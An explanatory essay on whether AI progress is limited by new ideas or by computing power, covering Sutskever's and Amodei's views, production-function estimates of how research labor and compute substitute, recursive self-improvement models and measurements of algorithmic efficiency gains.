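# Ideas, infrastructure and investment cycles in AI progress

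## The claim that AI progress alternates between two limits

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved since the early 2010s for two main reasons. Researchers have found better methods of building AI models, the programs that learn from data to write text, produce software or recognize images, and companies have built far more computing power to train and run them. Some people in the field think progress alternates between two limits, held back for some years by the supply of chips, electricity and construction, and then for some years by a lack of new ideas. They often add that investors may build too little in one phase and too much in the next, because data centers take a long time to plan and build and investors have to guess which limit will hold when they open.

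### Methods and computing power

A method is anything a researcher could write down about how to build a model, such as the layout of its network or the way it learns from mistakes. One example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same performance with less computing power in training. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computing power used to train OpenAI's o1, and R1 came close to o1 on some tests. This comparison comes from *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, and its figure for o1's computing power is largely a guess.

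*Compute* means computing power, whether a company uses it to train a model, run one for customers or test a research idea. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. They need fast memory and fast links to one another, because a processor does no work while it waits for data. NVIDIA's H800 chip has the same top speed as its H100 but slower memory and links, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that it gets less done per hour. Compute also requires electricity and buildings that house and cool the chips. When NVIDIA and OpenAI announced a joint building plan in September 2025, NVIDIA (2025) gave its size as at least 10 gigawatts of power, which meant millions of GPUs. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear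 reactor.

Compute is therefore the main expense of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 70% of this went on compute, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

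Building such capacity requires *capital expenditure*, which is spending on long-lived assets. A company that pays tens of billions of dollars for a data center is making a capital expenditure, while a lab that rents the same chips by the hour is not. *Lead time* is the time between deciding to build capacity and being able to use it. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, gives an example of the delay after a system is released: NVIDIA's GB200 came out in 2024, but gigawatt-scale sites full of them appeared only in 2026.

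The central term in the alternation claim is *binding constraint*, which means the input that would currently raise progress most if slightly more of it were available. In the 1990s, for instance, some researchers had good ideas about neural networks, but their computers were too small to show that the ideas worked, so compute was the binding constraint. The definition is about a small increase because a lab can spend most of its budget on one input and still gain more from slightly more of another.

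### Sutskever's periods

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of the alternation claim in a 25 November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*. Sutskever co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the current era of AI. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

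Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Around 2020, researchers found that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, gave regularly better results with more data, more compute and a larger network. This recipe appealed to companies because it was a fairly reliable way to turn money into improvement, while research might not lead to a discovery. The years from 2020 to 2025 therefore became an age of scaling. Sutskever said that these dates were approximate and that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

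He gave several reasons. One is that data is finite, so pre-training must eventually run out of text. Labs have already moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, but each long attempt uses a lot of compute and teaches the model relatively little. The forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) adds that the compute needed for this kind of growth rises quickly. While reinforcement learning was a small part of a training run, a lab could multiply it by ten with little effect on the total compute. Once it takes up half of the run, multiplying it by ten makes the whole run 5.5 times as large.

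Sutskever also thinks researchers already have enough compute to prove most new ideas. AlexNet used two GPUs, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. He granted that much more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when all its rivals use the same approach.

Sutskever's remaining reason is that scaling drew every lab into the same work, until there were "more companies than ideas". This is the hardest of his reasons to check, because he offered no count and labs keep their methods secret. He also declined to describe what SSI was working on.

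Sutskever therefore predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever: AI's bottleneck is ideas, not compute* overstated this, reporting that he had argued scaling "has hit a wall", which he had not said. Within days he posted a clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reported.

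Nobody has yet run the experiment. The total capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes nearly five years. A single company could get there sooner by taking a larger share of the chips. People could still argue about the result, since Sutskever never defined "transformed". AI has meanwhile solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics. That is a very large gain, but it doesn't refute him, because he thinks AI lacks the ability to learn new things as broadly and from as few examples as people do.

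In the interview, Sutskever described three periods, which is one and a half turns of a cycle at most, and he did not predict that another age of scaling would follow. His periods also describe what people worked on, which can differ from what held them back. Companies may have bought chips after 2020 because chips were the safe purchase, even if a good idea would have been worth more. His dates also need to be checked against the record since 2012.

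In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI, his company, had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a supply of chips that would raise its compute about tenfold, and quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". This sequence fits the alternation claim, since the idea came first and the demand for chips followed. A skeptic would answer that if the idea needed ten times more compute, SSI was short of compute all along. A press release from two business partners is not enough evidence to settle which interpretation is right.

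### Two rival views

Many people who study AI progress think methods and compute both matter all the time and grow together, rather than taking turns as the limit. *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum essay, contains a small calculation that treats them this way. It starts from an estimate that AI tools make engineering work at a lab 1.6 times faster. Overall AI progress then speeds up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is only part of the labor, labor needs compute for experiments before it yields better methods, and better methods need training compute and data alongside them.

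There is decent evidence that ideas and computing power both matter at the same time. Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example of a method that saves more compute the more of it a lab uses, so a larger data center can make a good idea more valuable. New ideas also kept appearing during the supposed age of scaling. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. A weak form of alternation is still possible, in which both inputs matter every year but the more limiting one changes from time to time. The disagreement would then be about how large the swings are.

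A more radical view is that compute is nearly always the limit. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, defended a version of it in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He still believes the argument of his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: raw compute, plenty of varied data, long training, a goal that the model can keep getting better at, and enough numerical stability for training to run. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path as pre-training, with scores rising by a similar amount each time training grows by the same factor.

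Amodei and Sutskever both say that labs are scaling up reinforcement learning and that models need vastly more data than people do. Sutskever takes this need for data as a sign that a principle is missing. Amodei calls it a real puzzle that probably doesn't matter, because he expects training on a wide enough range of tasks to produce general skill, as training on a wide enough range of text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. But data is also on Amodei's list, so a shortage of it would be a problem for his view too. Each man's theory also suits his company, because SSI has far less compute than Anthropic.

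Another argument for the compute limit grants that ideas are essential but holds that they are easy to come up with and hard to test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents this argument before replying to it. Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers must run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so each new improvement takes more experiments than the one before. If this is right, progress that seems to be limited by a lack of ideas is actually limited by how many experiments researchers can run.

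Company accounts give this some support. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating training data and models that were never released, so only part of it went on testing ideas. The error bars are wide and there are only three companies. Heavy spending on experiments also shows that labs value them, but not whether a tenth more compute would help a lab more than a tenth more good ideas.

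Whether ideas or compute limits progress depends a lot on how well researchers can tell in advance what will work. If good ideas are rare but researchers can usually recognize the ones they have, a few experiments will confirm a good idea, and doubling the lab's chips adds little. If a team can list a thousand plausible ideas in a week and only one of them works, progress goes as fast as the lab can rule out the other 999, and doubling its chips nearly doubles its pace. Patel asked Sutskever how a lab with fifty ideas and modest compute would know which one was the next transformer, given that the transformer won people over because it kept working at larger and larger scales. Sutskever replied that rivals spend much of their compute on serving customers, and that a truly different idea can be shown to work without the largest scale. This is a better answer to whether SSI can test its ideas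 at all than to whether small tests predict large results, where it is less convincing.

Other evidence counts against the strict compute view. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster retells an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. If so, the chips of 2015 were good enough, and a missing idea delayed the field by two years. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even if AI supplied unlimited mental labor. But they also thought that this labor would improve the choice and design of experiments, and that progress might run 2 to 20 times faster, which at the upper end would make compute a fairly loose limit.

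AI may also change which input is scarce. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in speed in a year, mostly because of AI. If models start producing many good ideas, compute could become the lasting limit on progress, and the alternation would end. But METR's finding is about well-scoped tasks, and the search for Sutskever's missing principle is extremely open-ended.

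### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of AI cycles usually mix three claims: that progress alternates between two limits, that investment overshoots, and that someone can forecast either pattern. Each could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that AI progress alternates between the two limits, one would need evidence that extra compute contributed more to progress than extra research in some years and less in others. A list of famous papers and large data centers isn't enough, because every period has both.

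Overshoot means that companies build more capacity than buyers will use at a price that repays its cost. This can happen even if compute never stops being the limit on AI progress. Amodei thinks compute matters more than almost anything, yet Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (2026) reports that he holds back on buying it because forecasts of AI's growth may be wrong. A lab must commit to chips long before it knows what its customers will pay. If the revenue comes late, the company may be in trouble even if the chips are excellent for research. The limits could also alternate without any overshoot if builders saw the change coming and slowed down in time.

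Forecasting is the most demanding use of the claim. A cycle can be real and still not help predict when a phase will end, because the length of each phase depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Sutskever gave only approximate dates even for periods that were already over. When Patel asked him how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a person, he said 5 to 20 years. A data center planned for a system that arrives in 5 years could be out of date if the system takes 20.

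## How research effort and computing power combine

Research effort and computing power can alternate as the limit on AI progress only if neither easily makes up for a shortage of the other. A lab that is short of chips might compensate if its researchers choose experiments more carefully. If careful thought can't replace experiments, extra researchers will soon be waiting for chips. Economists study such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields.

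### The production function

Most work on this question uses the constant-elasticity production function:

R = [a × C^((s − 1)/s) + (1 − a) × L^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

Here R is research effort, the amount of useful work that goes into finding better methods over some period. L is labor, the thinking and programming that researchers do, and C is the compute they have for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The *elasticity of substitution*, s, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about s percent.

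When s is near 0, the lab needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as a trucking company needs a driver for each truck. When s is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. When s is exactly 1, the formula requires dividing by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, C^a × L^(1 − a).

Suppose the weights are equal (a = 0.5) and a lab starts with one unit of each input, so that R is 1. The lab then multiplies its labor by ten and keeps its compute at 1. If s is 0.5, the exponent (s − 1)/s is −1, and R becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The table shows R for three values of s, and how much a further 1% of each input would then add.

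| s | Research effort after tenfold labor | Gain from 1% more labor | Gain from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 0.76% | 0.24% |

Before the hiring, 1% more of either input added 0.5%. With s at 0.5, 1% more compute now adds ten times as much as 1% more labor, so compute has become the binding constraint even though the lab has the same number of chips. If the lab then multiplies its compute by 100, 1% more labor will add ten times as much as 1% more compute, and labor will become the binding constraint.

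This is a simple version of the alternation claim, which requires the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute to be below 1. It also requires the two inputs to grow at different rates, because otherwise the balance between them never changes.

When s is below 1, even unlimited labor can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, which is 2 in the example with s at 0.5. Forethought used an s of about 0.83 to calculate the speedup from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers without more compute, and got about 30. At 0.9, the formula with equal weights gives about 500. A modest error in s can therefore change the result more than tenfold, and Epoch AI, in a passage that Forethought quotes, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of s.

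### Two estimates from the same four labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate s using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was what cloud providers charge to rent chips. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, so Whitfill and Wu could measure how strongly the labs had shifted toward it, which is s as defined above.

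Their basic version counts compute in arithmetic operations. It gives an s of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

The other version allows that experiments may have to grow along with the models. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the best current models. The relevant quantity is then the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The estimate of s in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An s of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

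The two versions give different answers because they measure the price of compute differently. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute over the period. One version uses the price of an arithmetic operation, which fell steeply, so the labs were probably using compute to replace something else. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. If the labs spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, they probably couldn't do without it.

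Neither estimate is very reliable. The basic version has better data, but accounting for training compute changed its estimate completely, which should not have happened if that version were right. The frontier version has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of research compute. They assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

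The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI, because Denain and Wu found that final training runs took under a tenth of the company's research and development compute that year. The estimates depend only on changes over time, so a wrong ratio would not affect them if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

The disagreement is about whether researchers need bigger experiments as frontier models grow. A lab could test this by asking similar teams, with the same staff and chips, to find improvements for models of different sizes. If the teams with the largest models made much less progress, the frontier version would be more accurate.

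Measuring s requires varying labor and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way forward because the existing data are so unreliable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* giving research teams random amounts of labor and compute. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

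The managers' answers could rule out the extremes, since doubling labor in the worked example adds nothing if s is 0 and 47% if s is 2.58. But doubling labor adds 33% if s is 0.5 and 46% if s is 2, and errors in the managers' guesses would easily hide that difference. An experiment with tenfold changes would distinguish 0.5 from 2 much better.

### The feedback loop in recursive self-improvement

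The size of s matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, modeled it in September 2026 as a set of feedback loops. In the core loop, better methods make models more capable, and more capable models speed up the search for better methods. Existing methods also affect the search directly, usually by leaving fewer easy improvements to find.

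The main question is whether progress would keep speeding up with no more human researchers and no more chips. The authors call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The authors assume that both tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.
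- **The effect of better methods on capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which enters the formula as 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

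The last number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, which would put the true average even further below the threshold.

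That average may hide a recent rise. The paper predicts that each point will be worth more than the last, and notes that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and using this in its formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% a point.

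In some of the loops, more capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for chips and data that make models more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues leave these financial loops out of the calculation, partly because they expect them to work more slowly. They also note that most of what labs spend depends on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. The loops can therefore continue for a while even if revenue doesn't keep up with spending.

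The model also allows for bursts of progress even if the supply of chips stays the same. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose AI can improve a part that accounts for half the cost of training, but not the rest. It could cut the cost of that part nearly to zero, which would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stall. The paper calls this a "growth spurt" and describes such spurts as very likely. During the stall, extra chips for AI researchers would help little, but a human idea for improving the remaining part could help a lot.

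### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

In many models of research, enough weak researchers can equal one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

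Greater efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do limit total research output. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. At that value, even unlimited AI labor raises output to at most about 6 times what the human staff would produce alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90% of them. Greater capability also has a limited effect by itself, because AI that can do more kinds of task still runs on the same chips, so the lab only spreads its existing AI labor across more tasks.

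With compute and human labor fixed, progress can therefore accelerate only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its return, which must be above 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles.

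He estimates AI capability from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. He combines these with data on how long tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human.

His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat this as the probability of an acceleration. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

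This doesn't contradict the estimate of 9%, because Tadepalli asks where AI progress would eventually lead if the measured trends held, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop has been since early 2025. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the process. In his model, though, low efficiency means the available chips provide too little AI labor, and a lab could also relieve that shortage by buying more chips.

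### When compute supplies the researchers

Labs have begun to buy part of their research labor as compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the median member of its research staff, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to about $150,000 over a 250-day working year. The person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Agents had worked fewer total hours than people before June, but by August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

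In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the dollar value of this use was doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). By November, the heaviest users among the researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Monthly doubling can't last long, because it would multiply the spending by about 4,000 in a year. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI estimates, so one company's agents would soon need chips now used for other work.

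Whitfill and Wu show that this changes the production function by making labor the sum of human and AI researchers. The number of AI researchers equals the compute available to run them, multiplied by software efficiency and divided by the compute each one needs. Compute then enters the formula twice, once for experiments and once for running AI researchers. A lab that is short of ideas can buy chips to run more AI researchers, so a shortage of ideas becomes partly a shortage of compute. If AI could do all the research, the two limits would largely merge, and the claim that they alternate would lose much of its meaning.

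A lab would still have to divide its chips between thinking and testing, and the best division depends on s. Suppose AI does all the thinking, the weights are equal, and the lab starts by giving half its chips to each. Then suppose AI researchers come to need only a tenth as many chips to do the same work. If s is 0.5, the lab should cut their share of the chips to 24%, because testing is now the scarcer input. If s is 2, it should raise their share to 91%.

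Spending data can't yet show which case is real, though they may eventually. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. But that share must have started at 1% or less, and it would have risen sharply at any value of s once agents first became useful.

OpenAI's use of chips in August 2026 is weak evidence that compute is now scarcer than ideas for experiments. On August 7, the company restricted where its Astra model could run, for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. However, labs rarely leave expensive chips idle, and the replacement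 experiments may have been much less valuable than the ones they displaced.

People also still limit research, because computing power currently supplies a lot of programming but little judgment about what to work on. OpenAI says that its staff still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what its agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

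### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Some work has to be done in sequence, even with plenty of chips and AI researchers. The production function above assumes that doubling both inputs doubles research effort. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption fails when the inputs become very large. His example is a robot factory. However many engineers join it today, its productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

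Many AI experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and each step of a training run has to wait for the step before it. If a project needs six experiments in a row and each takes two months, the project takes a year. With a hundred times as many chips of the same speed, researchers could run a hundred such projects at once, but each might still take a year.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI model tend to share biases, so a large team of them may keep having the same ideas. In other ways, they are easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can immediately read one another's code and notes. Trammell expects this to allow one large jump in how many researchers a project can use, but he doesn't think the number then becomes unlimited.

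How much AI speeds up progress depends on how fast labs get better at dividing up research, for example by improving the software that coordinates teams of agents. If that ability grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, Trammell's model gives the usual result and progress can accelerate. If it grows more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it grows more slowly still, AI may raise the rate of progress once without making it rise indefinitely.

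Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a reason to expect shorter waiting times. Better methods have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a two-month experiment may later take one month on the same chips. Whether this shortens the wait depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions is right. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size, better methods will let them finish sooner. But if every efficiency gain goes into training a larger model, and useful experiments have to grow with it, the wait may stay as long as before.

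Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, with the same deadline. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly labs can raise that limit.

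## How much of AI progress came from ideas and how much from computing power

By the usual measure, better methods and more computing power have contributed roughly similar amounts to AI progress. Better methods have cut the training compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. But this measure probably overstates the contribution of new ideas, because much of the gain came from applying a few older ideas with more chips.

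### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers choose a level of performance, find how much training compute a model needed to reach it in two different years, and divide the earlier figure by the later one. Suppose reaching a test score took 9 × 10^23 operations in 2022 and 10^23 in 2024. The requirement fell ninefold in two years, or threefold a year, since 3 × 3 = 9. The halving time is how long the requirement takes to fall by half. At threefold a year, it is 12 × log 2 / log 3, or about 7.6 months.

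Researchers can combine the gains from better methods and extra chips into one measure, *effective compute*, by multiplying actual compute by the efficiency of the methods. If a lab uses five times as much compute as a year ago and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 15-fold.

Because models from different years rarely have exactly the same score, one approach is to group models with similar scores and track how their training compute falls over time. Each group is small, so a single pair of models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this rate would imply a 5^12 improvement in efficiency per year, or more than 200 million-fold.

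The other approach fits a formula to many models at once, relating their performance to their compute and release date. Any improvement that compute doesn't explain counts as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. The improvement attributed to algorithms also includes the effects of anything else missing from the formula, such as better training data.

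### Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two older estimates. The first, from 2020, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. The second, the source of the threefold figure, comes from a 2024 study of hundreds of language models by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. That study estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. Its formula assumed that methods improve at a steady rate and are equally good at every lab. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval for its estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

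*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single capability scale. It estimated the effect of compute alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in compute but share the same methods and data. On average, multiplying compute by 2.7 added 0.168 points. The best models were gaining 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained, equivalent to about a sixfold increase in compute each year. The plausible range for that multiple was 1 to 50, mostly because estimates from the three families differed widely.

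In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate is higher partly because it includes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts annual growth at two- to sixfold for efficiency and fivefold for training compute.

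### Objections to the estimates

Labs with more compute may also have better methods, and a formula that treats all labs as equally good can't separate their effects. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the true growth rate as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Ho also finds his own tenfold figure hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Better data could explain part of that gain, as Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Labs now filter their training text heavily and use larger models to write training examples for smaller ones. The small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of its larger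 teacher model with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better model designs by combining public designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data reduced the computing power needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The overall gain was only 1.57-fold a year. They caution that large models may benefit less from careful data filtering, and that the main value of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show.

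*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay revised in February 2026, raises a broader objection. It estimates that, apart from the transformer, changes to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, and it calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact. If the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of training runs, researchers would have measured rising efficiency every year even if the field had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made its training runs larger.

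The essay also suggests that a guess by Anthropic's Amodei, that methods improve about fourfold a year, may involve double counting. Suppose a lab gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. It buys more chips, and the rate drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring the rate back to 60%. Their work looks like a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice.

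The essay checks its account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay divides this 600-fold saving into factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning software to the hardware and eight from better data. These factors are guesses, so the example shows only that the essay's account is possible. Its low total also leaves out the gain from training models to reason at length, which Epoch AI estimates at about tenfold on some tests.

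### Testing the innovations one by one

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern transformer. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

Most of the gains were small. A newer way of marking the order of words reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (a simple operation inside the network) by 1.17, and a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model during training, by 1.67. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but the four together achieved only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that testing parts separately exaggerates the progress because an old part works worse in a new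 design than it did in the old one.

In these small models, the full change from a pre-transformer network to a modern transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for innovations that couldn't be tested, such as better data, raised the total to only about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They then compared transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of different sizes. The LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, was the standard design before the transformer. With each tenfold increase in compute, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell by about 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. This makes the transformer a *scale-dependent innovation*, a method whose advantage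 grows with compute.

The other large change whose effect depended on scale was a correction to how labs divided their compute between model size and training data. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The correction made little difference to small models but saved a lot of compute in training large ones.

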